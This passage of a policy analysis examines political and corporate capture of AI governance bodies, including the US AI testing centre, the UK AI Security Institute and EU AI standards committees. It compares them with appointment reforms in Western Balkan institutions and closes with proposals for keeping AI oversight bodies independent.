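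He kept his post, which weakens two theories. A client of the Democrats should have lost his post when his patron lost power, and a president determined to keep everyone connected with Anthropic out of the centre would presumably have removed him first. Perhaps the directorship was too visible to give to a former Anthropic employee during the company's feud with the Pentagon.

### Advisory boards in Washington

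American advisory boards are easier to replace than testing staff because a president can usually end them without interrupting any work. The Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024. More than half of its 22 members were company executives, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft. In the first days of Trump's second term, the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the AI board.

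Because the department dismissed everyone, the decision is weak evidence of how it viewed the AI board. Independent oversight probably lost little, since companies were advising the government on risks from their own products. But the dismissal also removed the academics and civil rights advocates who could have disagreed with the companies.

The National AI Advisory Committee has a firmer legal basis because Congress required its creation in a law that took effect in January 2021, so the president cannot simply abolish it. But the Commerce Secretary chooses its members, and an administration that does not want its advice can leave seats empty as terms end, an option Serbia's parliament also had at REM.

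The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology changes with each administration. Trump replaced Biden's council in January 2025. Sacks moved to the new council in 2026 after leaving his White House job. Its members also include Larry Ellison, the executive chairman of Oracle. The Revolving Door Project, a group that investigates corporate influence on government, describes Ellison as a long-time Republican donor. It says he has given tens of millions of dollars to groups supporting the party's candidates for Congress and held a fundraiser for Trump before the 2020 election.

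The council matters more now that Trump has commissioned a report from it on the risks of AI. Ellison's company earns money from AI data centres, so he has an interest in the report's findings. A patron might also repay donations like his with a seat. But with a fortune of about $216 billion, he does not depend on Trump for a living, and he could easily make his views known without a seat on an advisory council. If he is a client, he is the kind Trantidis describes, with more bargaining power than the politician. Biden's council also had industry members, from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

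### The United Kingdom

In June 2023 the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute in November. Hogarth, a technology investor, had recently written an essay in the *Financial Times* warning against a race to build "God-like AI". In it he disclosed that he had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic.

This was at least as large a conflict of interest as Burns's, but the British government treated it as manageable and said it had agreed arrangements with Hogarth. He had also taken a public position on the question his taskforce would study, so critics could have accused Sunak of choosing someone who would tell him what he already believed. Hogarth remained chair after Labour won the July 2024 election. As with Christiano, his staying on under the other party is evidence that he did not depend on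 the politician who appointed him.

The new Labour government soon faced a dispute about appointments at the institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Emily Middleton, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, had worked for Peter Kyle while he was in opposition. The firm paid for her secondment, which Kyle declared as a donation worth more than £60,000. After Kyle became the minister in charge, the department gave her a senior post without an open competition, under an exception to the usual rules.

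Conservatives called this cronyism. The government replied that it needed experienced people quickly, and Middleton had spent years advising governments on digital services. The Civil Service Commission, which supervises the exceptions, then reviewed how departments had used them since the election.

This looks more like an exchange of favours than anything known about the US centre. A firm gave a politician valuable help, and the person who provided it then received a post in his department. But the donation was public, there is no evidence that anyone promised the job in return, and a minister may reasonably want to keep a capable adviser. Middleton worked on digital government, and no one has shown that the appointment affected the institute's tests.

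In February 2025 Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. According to Meyer, the government said the institute would no longer work on bias or AI-generated disinformation. Days earlier, the UK had joined the US in refusing to sign a declaration on responsible AI at a summit in Paris. The new name may have been meant to please Washington, but a government can also openly decide that a testing body should focus on weapons and cyber-attacks. Ministers announced the change and answered for it in parliament, so it fits the democratic argument for political control quite well.

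The institute has since grown closer to the rest of the state. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. Critics of CAISSI fear a similar closeness to the head of government. In Britain, this closeness seems to have helped the institute influence other agencies, as Toral's work on connected managers would predict. Companies still credit the institute's staff with finding faults in their models.

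That comparison favours the British institute, but it relies on what companies and governments choose to publish. A company can publish the vulnerabilities it has fixed and omit those it has not. If ministers in London had withheld a report, the public record would not show that it existed.

### The record and the four signs

Burns's removal is the best evidence for the first sign, that loyalty decides the choice, because reporters named a political reason and a respected candidate lost the post. But it does not show that the department preferred loyalty to ability, since Fall was a credible choice. It would help to have the missing documents, which are the shortlist, any record of a conflict-of-interest review, and whatever message led the department to change its mind. It would also help to compare Burns with a candidate who had just left a company that was on better terms with the president.

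By contrast, the evidence suggests that prominent staff have not depended on a patron, which is the second sign. Burns and Fall both had careers outside party politics, and Christiano and Hogarth kept their posts when a different party took power. Raman is in a weaker position as acting director, but he also heads NIST. Dependence may be greater among less prominent staff, about whom much less is known.

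The third sign, a wider exchange of posts for support, has not been reported at the US centre. No account of the directors' appointments mentions campaign work, a donation or a promise of future support. Ellison's seat and Middleton's post come closer to such an exchange, but both are outside the testing institutes. Checking donation records could test this further, though it would miss support given in other ways.

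The evidence on the fourth sign, a shift in the body's output, is mixed. Officials close to the president restricted what the centre publishes about American models, and it publishes less than its critics want. But showing that the output favours a patron would require comparing the centre's private findings on Anthropic with those on companies friendlier to the administration. The restriction, whatever its purpose, prevents outsiders from making that comparison.

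There is thus good evidence of political control over the US centre's leadership and publications, but almost none of clientelist exchange. Investigators in North Macedonia and Kosovo had recordings, whereas the American record consists mainly of anonymous briefings, official statements and letters from members of Congress. These sources are useful for showing who gave an order, but they would probably not reveal a deal over an appointment.

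## Who sits on AI standards committees, and the case that companies are the main threat

Politicians have much less say over the committees that write AI standards than over testing institutes, because companies choose and pay many of the members. The committees are therefore hard for a ruling party to capture, but they are a good place to look for capture by companies.

### From a national committee to an international vote

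Suppose an engineer at a German software firm wants to help write the European standard on AI risk management. Her firm joins DIN, the German standards body, and pays a membership fee. She can then join DIN's AI committee, called a mirror committee because it follows the European and international work. DIN can send her as an expert to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 to write AI standards. It can also send her to SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the international organisations ISO and IEC.

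Her employer pays her salary while she does this work. Experts typically also cover their own travel and hotels, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. A multinational can easily afford this and can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch, while a charity may struggle to send one person.

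Experts in JTC 21's working groups speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries. They decide by consensus, which in standards work means that no important party maintains a serious objection. The convenor who leads the group judges whether it has reached consensus, which gives convenors considerable power.

Once a draft is ready, the national bodies have 12 weeks to vote and send comments, a stage called the Enquiry (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). Each mirror committee decides its country's position, and the head of the national delegation must follow it. In formal votes at CEN and CENELEC, larger countries' votes count for more, while at SC 42 each participating country has one vote.

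Consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses each have an EU-funded organisation that takes part in JTC 21 but cannot vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that members of the public can also comment during the Enquiry without joining their national body. However, the experts have already written the draft by then.

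### Legal weight and the first official standard

The AI Act leaves many difficult questions to these committees. For example, it requires that the remaining risk from a high-risk system be "acceptable", but does not define how much risk is acceptable. A company that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply only once the European Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company may comply another way, but it must then show that its method is good enough. For most high-risk systems, companies also assess their own compliance.

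In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such standards form part of EU law, although private organisations write them. The European Commission therefore has to check each one before citing it. In February 2026 the Commission reported that seven of its officials were registered as observers at JTC 21, and that about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it.

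The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025, but JTC 21 fell behind. That October, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the Enquiry went well. CEN and CENELEC called this an exceptional and temporary measure. Comments from the Enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. The measures also included small drafting groups of already active experts, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Both changes favour people who can work on standards full time, many of whom work for large companies.

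The first AI standard to gain legal effect was EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems companies use to control how they develop and check AI. It seems to have gone through a formal vote, since iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists one that closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Other standards are further behind. The one on AI cybersecurity reached the Enquiry stage only in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* forecasts publication in January 2027. There is still some time, because the amended AI Act will not take full effect until 2028.

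### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and under their code of conduct participants must not reveal who else took part. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they were involved, then added others identified as members by colleagues or in conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 (38%) represented companies and 24 (17%) consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) represented universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) represented civil society.

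Nearly a quarter of the company representatives came from US corporations, including four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM. More than half came from European companies, most of which seemed to have only one person on the committee.

The 55% figure counts consultants as industry. This is often reasonable, because insiders said large firms pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the firms have no office, and consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they represent. But some consultants may work for small firms or public bodies, and without consultants, companies are well short of a majority.

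The list is also incomplete, since the Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 and they included all 143, the share for companies and consultancies could be as low as 39% or as high as 68%, depending on who the other 57 were. A bias in who mentions their membership online is plausible, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect one. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act can attract customers by mentioning JTC 21, while a civil servant gains little from doing so.

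The membership lists that national bodies publish are more reliable. By the group's count, industry made up more than half of the AI committees in France and the UK, and 30 of the 52 members in the Netherlands. Civil society had 4% of the members in France and two of 89 in the UK. These figures probably understate company influence, because many members do little. An officer on one national committee said about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

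The European Commission has described JTC 21's membership in two different ways. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later it cited a questionnaire from JTC 21's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both accounts could be true if the independents include self-employed consultants. The Commission gave no response rate, and the results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check.

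Even the Commission cannot easily find out who employs the experts. The platform shows only which national body appointed each one, so an engineer from Microsoft's Dublin office and an Irish professor would both appear as Irish experts.

CEN and CENELEC defended their rules in an annex to the Commission's reply. They said working documents should stay within the cooperating bodies, and cited the public Enquiry, a website and a newsletter as signs of unusual openness. The Commission also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude employees of AI providers, and much of the technical knowledge with them. This is a good argument against banning company experts, but it does little to justify withholding the names of their employers.

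The campaigners took their complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration and thought the Commission's review of standards was meaningful, but she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency (summarised in European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

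### Models, skills and money

A high share of company members gives companies the opportunity to capture a committee. The broader argument is that companies are more likely than political parties to capture AI bodies because they have what those bodies need. Companies have the most advanced models, employ most of the people who understand them, and can pay for years of meetings. They also keep these advantages regardless of who wins an election.

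For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned academic capture, and nine mentioned the management of information that reaches policymakers. Seven mentioned the influence that comes from a company's status, and seven mentioned media capture.

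None of these channels requires a seat on a public body or help from a party. But the numbers are only counts of the experts who mentioned each channel, and 17 interviews cannot establish how often companies succeed.

Later work supports parts of the argument. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to AI. Policymakers who recognise that they lack expertise ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for companies with an interest in the answer.

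Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in helping with the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, but only the model providers were to attend dedicated workshops with the people chairing the drafting. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that a later investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, concluded that big technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" from early on. Both groups campaign against lobbying, and better access does not prove that the companies got the text they wanted. But companies that can speak directly to the people leading the drafting have less need of a sympathetic minister to represent their interests.

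AI companies have far more money than the four organisations that the EU funds to represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses in standard-setting. Those four share about €4.2 million a year for all their work on standards, not just AI. One of the nine-figure pay packages that AI companies have offered star researchers would cover those grants for about twenty years.

Company experts also depend on a patron, as clients do, though their patron is a firm. An engineer who publicly opposes her employer's position may well fear for her job.

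Whether companies use these advantages to change the text matters more than how many people they send. The best evidence comes from a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, which a Microsoft employee had edited. According to an expert who served on both SC 42 and JTC 21, large technology companies pushed for Europe to use it for the AI Act's quality management requirements. But the standard covers organisations rather than products, which are what the Act deals with. It also treats risk as risk to the organisation, which the expert said would have let firms balance profit against human rights.

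The companies did not get what they wanted, because the Commission judged 42001 unsuitable and JTC 21 developed EN 18286, which took effect in October 2026. The convenor of the group responsible for EN 18286 came from the organisation representing small businesses. However, the Microsoft employee who had edited 42001 was also an editor of the European standard, and the experts agreed to follow the international text where they could. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees thought the delay was deliberate.

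Companies therefore had considerable influence over the starting point, but the Commission's power to reject the result limited that influence. Companies may face less resistance at SC 42, where no public authority has to approve the text. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of the international standards that JTC 21 was drawing on, and six of them represented companies.

Companies also want different things from AI rules. A European medical device maker that builds a chatbot into its products might want strict duties on the American firm that supplies the model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, could try to capture an AI regulator too. They would probably want stricter rules than the public interest requires.

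Companies are clearly more likely than politicians to capture standards committees. The argument that companies are the main threat applies less well to the US centre. Having the best models did not give Anthropic control there, and politicians blocked a director who had worked for the company and restricted what the testers could publish.

### How a government could stack a committee

A government would have to start with its national standards body. Some are private associations, such as Germany's DIN, and others belong to the state, as in Ireland and China. If ministers could choose the body's director or threaten its budget, they could get friendly firms admitted to the mirror committee, pay the firms' fees and travel, and have an employee of one firm lead the delegation. In a small country where only five experts attend regularly, three or four new members could change the national position.

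Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies hire consultants to fill national standards committees with allies. One expert described people from seven countries expressing very similar opinions and added, "you realise they all have the same line manager." The interviewees did not describe a ruling party doing the same.

Serbia and North Macedonia are full members of CEN and CENELEC, so their standards institutes can vote on JTC 21's drafts even though neither country is in the EU. To judge how exposed the institutes are, one would need to know who appoints the director, on what grounds the government can dismiss that person, and who decides which firms may join the AI committee. Control over admission could shape a mirror committee much as control over nominators shaped REM's Council.

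A Balkan party would gain little from the votes themselves. The two countries hold two of the 34 national memberships, and Serbia has about 1% of the members' combined population. Members must also adopt every European standard unchanged and withdraw any conflicting national standard, so a captured institute could not write an easier version for a friend of the party. The party would gain more by controlling the market surveillance authority, which decides whether the friend's product complies.

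### When a party and a company work together

Ireland shows how a government and a company can align without clientelism. A Microsoft employee headed the delegation of NSAI, the state standards body, which held a JTC 21 meeting in the company's Dublin office in February 2024. The Commission responded that national bodies choose the venue and that a university had hosted the next meeting, in Bath. Microsoft is a large employer in Ireland, so ministers could sincerely believe that what helps the company helps the country. Calling the arrangement clientelist would require evidence that Microsoft had supported a political party in return.

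A clientelist version could work even in a country with almost no influence over the standard's text. Suppose a ruling party has a donor's software firm admitted to the national mirror committee. The firm's staff see each draft, so they know months in advance what the standard will require. Soon after the standard becomes official, a ministry announces a tender open only to products that already meet it, with a deadline four weeks away. Only the donor's product is ready in time. The firm wins the contract without an unfair standard or a rigged vote, and part of its profit pays for the party's next campaign.

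In this example, the party gives the firm a committee seat and a contract in exchange for expertise and money. A party has trouble filling an AI body when it has few loyal experts, but this shortage matters less if it can borrow the firm's engineers. The contract also gives the firm a buyer, which it could not get by lobbying a committee. The same network could shut out a rival by keeping it off the committee or by having a friendly authority investigate its products.

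No AI standards committee is known to have been part of such a deal. The closest Balkan parallel is the suspicion that public money helped a friend of the SNS buy two television stations whose licences REM later renewed. According to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), four civil society organisations complained about the Commission's choice of a special envoy for industrial AI, alleging a conflict of interest. The complaint concerns a political appointment and possible company ties, but it is not evidence that anyone traded the post for support.

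A change of government can help to distinguish company capture from the combined kind. A firm whose influence comes from its models and engineers should keep it whoever wins the election, while a firm whose influence comes from a party should start losing contracts and committee seats when that party loses power, possibly to friends of the new government. Losing influence is stronger evidence of dependence on a party than keeping it is of company capture, because a rich firm can make friends with the new government before the old one has left.

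## Reforms meant to keep appointments independent, and their results

For three decades, governments, foreign officials and campaigners have tried to stop parties from filling independent institutions in the Western Balkans with loyalists. Several reforms worked for a time, but parties then usually got around them at a stage of the appointment process that the reforms did not cover, such as the choice of nominators or the timing of a vote.

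### Foreign appointees in Bosnia

A party cannot easily place a client in a post that only a foreigner may hold. The Dayton agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 1995, used this rule for the central bank. The International Monetary Fund chose the first governor, who could not be a citizen of Bosnia or a neighbouring country. The other board members came from the three main ethnic groups, and the governor could break ties between them. Peter Nicholl, a New Zealander who did not owe his career to any Bosnian party, was governor from 1997 to the end of 2004.

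The bank's currency, the convertible mark, has kept its fixed exchange rate since 1998, but much of this is due to another safeguard. For the first six years, the constitution forbade the bank to create money to lend, so even a governor loyal to a party could not have financed its spending. The exchange rate also held under the Bosnian governors who followed Nicholl. Politics affected the bank mainly by delaying appointments. When the board's term ended in 2021, Bosnia's three-member presidency took more than two years to agree on a new board, and the old one stayed on.

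A broadcasting regulator has far more discretion. In 1998 the High Representative, the international official who supervises the peace agreement, set up a media commission to deal with stations still spreading wartime hatred. In 2001 he merged it with the telecoms regulator to form the Communications Regulatory Agency. Foreigners ran the agency until 2003, when a Bosnian, Kemal Huseinović, took over. His term expired in 2007, and for years the government neither reappointed nor replaced him, which left him as exposed as Serbia's acting managers. A later director, Draško Milinović, had headed the public broadcaster of Republika Srpska, the Serb-run part of the country. Critics considered the broadcaster's news coverage loyal to the party in power there.

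Foreign appointment therefore addressed dependence on a local patron, but only while the arrangement lasted. It also weakened democratic accountability, because Bosnian voters could not remove the High Representative or anyone he chose.

### Outside vetting in Albania

Constitutional changes in 2016 required about 800 Albanian judges and prosecutors to explain where their property came from, account for any contacts with organised crime and submit their past work for review. Albanian commissions decided the cases, but foreign judges and prosecutors, on a mission led by the European Commission, could read the files and recommend appeals. The people under review bore the burden of proof, so a judge with a modest salary and an expensive villa had to show how she had paid for it.

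More than half of those who went through vetting lost their posts or left. *Albania*, Dafa's chapter in a study by the Dutch institute Clingendael, reports that the process removed virtually every judge on the Constitutional Court and the High Court. The EU then required both courts to be working again before the first accession conference could take place. In December 2020, parliament and the president filled three seats on the Constitutional Court. The law required at least three candidates for each seat, but two seats had one candidate each and the third had two. The EU praised the appointments as successes.

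Vetting is also a poor test of party loyalty, because a judge who always rules for the government would pass if he lived modestly and had no ties to organized crime. Its best result came indirectly, through SPAK, the special prosecution office, which recruited prosecutors who had passed. SPAK has since pursued the former president Ilir Meta, the managers of AKSHI and the Socialist mayor of Tirana, Erion Veliaj. These cases do not establish guilt, but prosecutors who were clients of the Socialist Party are unlikely to have arrested its most prominent mayor.

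### Open contests and outside nominators

North Macedonia's 2019 contest for its anti-corruption commission addressed the first sign of clientelist capture, which is that loyalty decides who is appointed. Selectors interviewed the candidates in public and scored them, and journalists and civil society groups took part. A rejected candidate who scored higher than the appointee has written evidence that she was stronger, and such evidence would have helped prosecutors in Kosovo's Pronto case. The commissioners later investigated hiring under the government then in power, which suggests that the method worked.

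A majority of selectors can still rig the result. Suppose candidates can earn up to 60 points for experience, which anyone can check, and up to 40 for the interview. An expert has 50 points for experience and a loyalist has 35. Two neutral selectors give each of them 30 for the interview, while three party selectors give the expert 10 and the loyalist 40. The expert averages 18 for the interview and the loyalist 36, so the loyalist wins by 71 points to 68. Outsiders can see who produced this result if parliament publishes each selector's marks, but the totals alone make the contest look fair.

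An honest contest for appointments also does not guarantee that the government will act on the appointees' recommendations. MCMS's *Tackling Corruption on the Road to EU Accession in the Western Balkans* (2025) reports that by March 2025 the Macedonian authorities had fully carried out only 18% of the 154 anti-corruption measures planned for 2024, and that half remained unimplemented. Tatjana Dimitrovska, who by then led a new group of commissioners, blamed administrative obstacles and a lack of political support.

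Some laws let civil society nominate members so that parties cannot supply all the candidates. At REM, the ruling parties could respond by letting friendly associations nominate. In Montenegro, the governing DPS removed members instead. Civil society nominees on the council of RTCG, the public broadcaster, had helped to choose a director whom many critics of the government considered independent. In 2017 and 2018 parliament dismissed two council members, Nikola Vukčević and Goran Đurović, after the anti-corruption agency found they had conflicts of interest. The council's new majority then dismissed the director, Andrijana Kadija. Courts later ruled the two members' dismissals unlawful, but by then RTCG had new management. One independent body had supplied the grounds for changing another, so a good nomination rule at a single institution may achieve little if a party controls the institutions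 around it.

### Fixed terms and large majorities

Staggered terms slow a party's takeover of a board by opening only a few seats at a time. On a nine-member board with six-year terms, three seats might come up every two years, so a new government would fill six seats within four years and have a majority by the next election. With nine-year terms and one vacancy a year, a majority would take five years, longer than a normal parliament, so a party would usually have to win two elections to get one. Staggering gives less protection against a party that keeps winning. Over its 14 years in power, the SNS would have filled every seat under either system.

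Whether staggered terms protect independence also depends on members leaving on schedule. Albania's constitution renews a third of the Constitutional Court every three years, but vetting emptied most of the court at once, so whoever had the power to appoint members then had unusual influence over it.

Rules that require a large majority for appointments force parties to negotiate. In Montenegro, they produced judges with cross-party support, but they also left the Constitutional Court unable to decide cases for months. The fallback when no candidate reaches the threshold matters as much as the threshold itself, because it determines who gains from blocking an appointment. Blocking helps a party that wants an idle regulator if the seat stays empty, but it helps whoever chose the old member if that member stays on, as at Bosnia's central bank.

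Since the constitutional changes of 2022, Serbia's parliament has needed a two-thirds majority to elect four members of the council that appoints judges. To avoid deadlock, a five-member commission decides by simple majority if parliament fails to elect them. The commission consists of the speaker of parliament, the presidents of the Constitutional Court and Supreme Court, the chief prosecutor and the ombudsman. A ruling party that can count on three of these five has little reason to compromise in parliament.

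The same two-thirds rule now limits those who want to undo the SNS's influence. Two-thirds of Serbia's parliament is 167 MPs, and the Student List has 140. The seven MPs outside the two main groups would bring it to only 147, so it needs votes from Vučić's coalition.

### Why compliance rose while democracy declined

The EU has demanded many such reforms as conditions of membership. In *How EU conditionality entrenches state capture in the Western Balkans*, Richter and Wunsch found that formal compliance with these conditions rose steadily across the region while democracy stagnated or declined. They attribute this gap to state capture, which lets governments pass the required laws without changing how power works. They argue that the EU's conditions unintentionally entrenched capture in three ways, though they do not claim that the EU caused it.

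The EU pressed governments to open their markets before a full legal framework existed, and a small elite made private gains and built networks that influence politicians. The EU's conditions are also set from above and leave little room for debate at home, so a government can push laws through and sideline its opponents. Finally, progress towards membership and frequent meetings with senior European officials make corrupt leaders look legitimate.

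Some of the Albanian evidence fits the argument about power well. In January 2020, shortly before EU ministers were to vote on opening accession talks, the Albanian government issued a decree containing a package of measures against organised crime. Dafa recounts that the package placed SPAK in a task force under the interior minister. The Albanian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, objected that the changes needed parliament's approval and undermined the prosecutors' independence. The EU delegation and the US embassy praised the measures.

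Funding has also favoured governments. According to MCMS, Serbia received about €184 million from the EU for the rule of law and anti-corruption work between 2014 and 2020, while Serbian civil society groups receive about €350,000 for promoting transparency and monitoring the public sector. The first figure is more than 500 times the second, although they cover different periods and leave out other grants.

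Counting completed reforms can hide whether the important ones were made. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Venecijanska komisija* reports that Serbia's draft changes to disputed judicial laws fully met seven of nine key recommendations from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. That count means little if one of the other two concerns who controls prosecutors. In *Integrity and Independence of Criminal Justice Institutions in the Western Balkans* (Zvekić and Vlassis, 2025), the Croatian law professor Sunčana Roksandić similarly finds that putting international standards into national law has brought few tangible results against senior officials who stole public funds.

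The claim that EU conditions made capture worse is harder to establish. The full article, *Money, Power, Glory*, tests it on Serbia with a congruence analysis, which checks whether events in one case match a theory's predictions. Other theories might predict the same events, and no similar country without EU conditions is available for comparison. Democracy also declined in Hungary and Poland, which had already joined the EU. Timing weakens the argument about money, because Serbia sold many of its state companies in the early 2000s, long before it became a candidate. The IMF and World Bank also favoured privatisation.

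A rival explanation is that the conditions were too weak. MCMS argues that Hungary's obstruction of EU decisions emboldened Balkan elites and made the conditions less credible. Leaders who doubt that their countries will ever be allowed to join have reason to pass easy laws and avoid harder changes. This would produce the same gap between compliance and democracy but call for a different remedy. MCMS wants the EU to tie its money to measurable results, whereas Richter and Wunsch think that refining the conditions will not be enough and want the EU to strengthen parliaments and civil society.

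Both remedies have some support. EU pressure helped create SPAK and bring back REM's four independent members, so conditions can have real effects. Stronger parliaments would help only if the opposition gained real influence in them, because parliament filled REM's seats. There is strong evidence that the EU rewarded form over substance, but only suggestive evidence that its conditions entrenched capture. Either way, the Commission should give a candidate country little credit for having an AI authority until it has checked who runs the authority and how they were appointed.

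### Captured members with valid terms

Reform is hardest when a new government inherits officials it distrusts but cannot lawfully dismiss. Ending partisanship in public posts is one of the three main aims of the Student List's programme, according to Bianet's *Sırbistan Öğrenci Listesi'nin 11 maddelik planı, hükümet programı olacak* (2026). Four days after the election, the movement asked the president of the Constitutional Court and the heads of the police, the intelligence services and several prosecutors' offices to resign (*Studentska lista traži ostavke čelnika policije, BIA, VBA i tužilaštava* (2026)).

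It has also promised lustration, which means examining officials' past conduct and holding accountable those who abused their office, often by barring them from public posts. The plan combines this with a law on seizing illegally acquired property (*Kako bi izgledala lustracija po planu Studentske liste*, 2026). Serbians have debated lustration for a quarter of a century without applying it (BBC News, *Gde je lustracija primenjena i zašto nije u Srbiji*, 2026). Serbia passed a lustration law in 2003 but never carried it out, and Petrović (2026), in *Za Vučića i njegove ljude ovo bi bilo kobno*, asks whether the country will now revive it.

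People who favour removal argue that fixed terms exist so that members can serve the public, but a member appointed for loyalty uses that protection to serve a patron. Voters may have chosen a new government partly to end this abuse, yet the old party's appointees could block that government for years. A party that expects to lose also has a strong reason to fill seats just before the election if it knows the next government will leave its appointees in place. The argument is strongest where the original appointment broke the law, because the member never had a valid claim to the full term.

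The main objection to removal is that the new government would decide which of its opponents' appointees are captured. At REM, nobody has proved that any of the four supposedly friendly members traded support for a seat. If one majority can dismiss members on suspicion, so can the next. A six-year term would then last only until the next election, and independent members would have to please whoever might win. Removal could also break European law, as it did when Hungary ended its data protection supervisor's term early. The Brazilian schools show that replacing many people at once can do damage even if the replacements are good.

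Events in Serbia since the election give some support to the case for leaving members in place. Moratti (2026), in *Serbia after the vote*, reports that REM had received 131 complaints about Informer in the past year and had been unable to reach a majority on the most sensitive cases. After the election, all eight members backed a seven-day penalty on one Informer programme. No Council member had been dismissed when REM imposed further penalties on Informer and suspended programmes on Prva and Kurir TV on 10 November.

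The vote may show only that some members switched their support to whoever now holds power. A better test of their independence would be how they handle a complaint against a station that supports the Student List.

Asking people to resign avoids the legal problem, but the political problem remains. Manja Grčić, the director general of RTS, resigned on 28 October, a day after the Student List and a group of employees demanded that the management leave. Many had doubted she deserved the post when she got it in February. The same pressure would also work on an independent director, and a future SNS majority could use it.

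In December 2023, Poland's new government used company law to replace the heads of the public broadcasters, bypassing a media council that the previous majority had created. Supporters thought this was the only way to end party control, but some lawyers who had opposed the old government doubted that it was legal.

Individual review is slower but fairer, because each person can answer specific charges before someone other than the new government. In *Xhoxhaj v. Albania* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the dismissal of a Constitutional Court judge who had failed vetting. Albania's vetting took years and left its top courts without enough judges.

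A new government should probably start with the seats it can fill without removing anyone. Six members of the RTS management board have served out their terms, according to РТС's *Савет РЕМ-а*, and REM's ninth seat is still empty. Courts can then examine appointments that broke the rules and members accused of misconduct. Removing a whole board is easier to justify when the board can block every other remedy, as a captured constitutional court could, than when one lawful appointment would change its majority. Any new dismissal rules should be ones the government would accept if its opponents introduced them.

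### Proposals for AI bodies

The most common proposal for AI safety institutes is to give them a statutory basis, as the bill to write the US centre into law would do. A statute can make a director less dependent on a patron by fixing the term and limiting dismissal, though after *Slaughter* the US Congress may be able to do this only for a body without executive power. The Balkan record gives the proposal weak support, because REM had a detailed statute and legal protection generally works better against removal than against partisan selection. The law would therefore also need to cover appointments, for instance by requiring candidates' scores to be public and setting a deadline for replacing an acting director.

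Detailed rules can also help people evade them. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models a government that sets rules for how officials check AI-assisted decisions, without knowing whether its successor will be democratic. In the model, clear, standard rules make open violations easier to catch, but they also let a hostile successor learn exactly what will pass. Beyond a certain point, more standardisation can therefore increase the risk from such a successor. The model covers administrative decisions, not appointments, but REM's list of nominators was open to similar use because a party could see from it which kinds of association it needed to control.

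A duty to publish addresses the fourth sign, a shift in the body's output. The Balkan record is more encouraging here. Šabić could question REM's choice of channels to monitor because the list was known, whereas secrecy around some AKSHI contracts made them hard to check. Publicity helped people notice a problem but did not make REM correct it. An AI testing body could be required to publish the name of each model tested, the date the test ended and any request to change the report, leaving out dangerous details. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for AI companies' internal decisions, under which companies may keep a record's content secret but must disclose that the record exists.

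Budgets set for several years make a body less dependent on the minister who funds it, but there is little evidence from the Balkans that they work. North Macedonia's data protection directorate controlled its own budget and still preferred to stay idle. Secure funding helps only when people are already willing to act. It may matter more for AI testers, who need expensive computing power and could lose a year's work to a sudden budget cut.

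Having evaluators in several countries makes it harder to suppress a warning. If three institutes each had a 30% chance of withholding a bad result, and each decided independently, the chance that all three would withhold it would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But if all three rely on the same company for access, one threat from that company could silence them all, and the chance could be close to 30%. Having several evaluators also provides the comparison needed to detect a shift in output, if they test the same version of a model.

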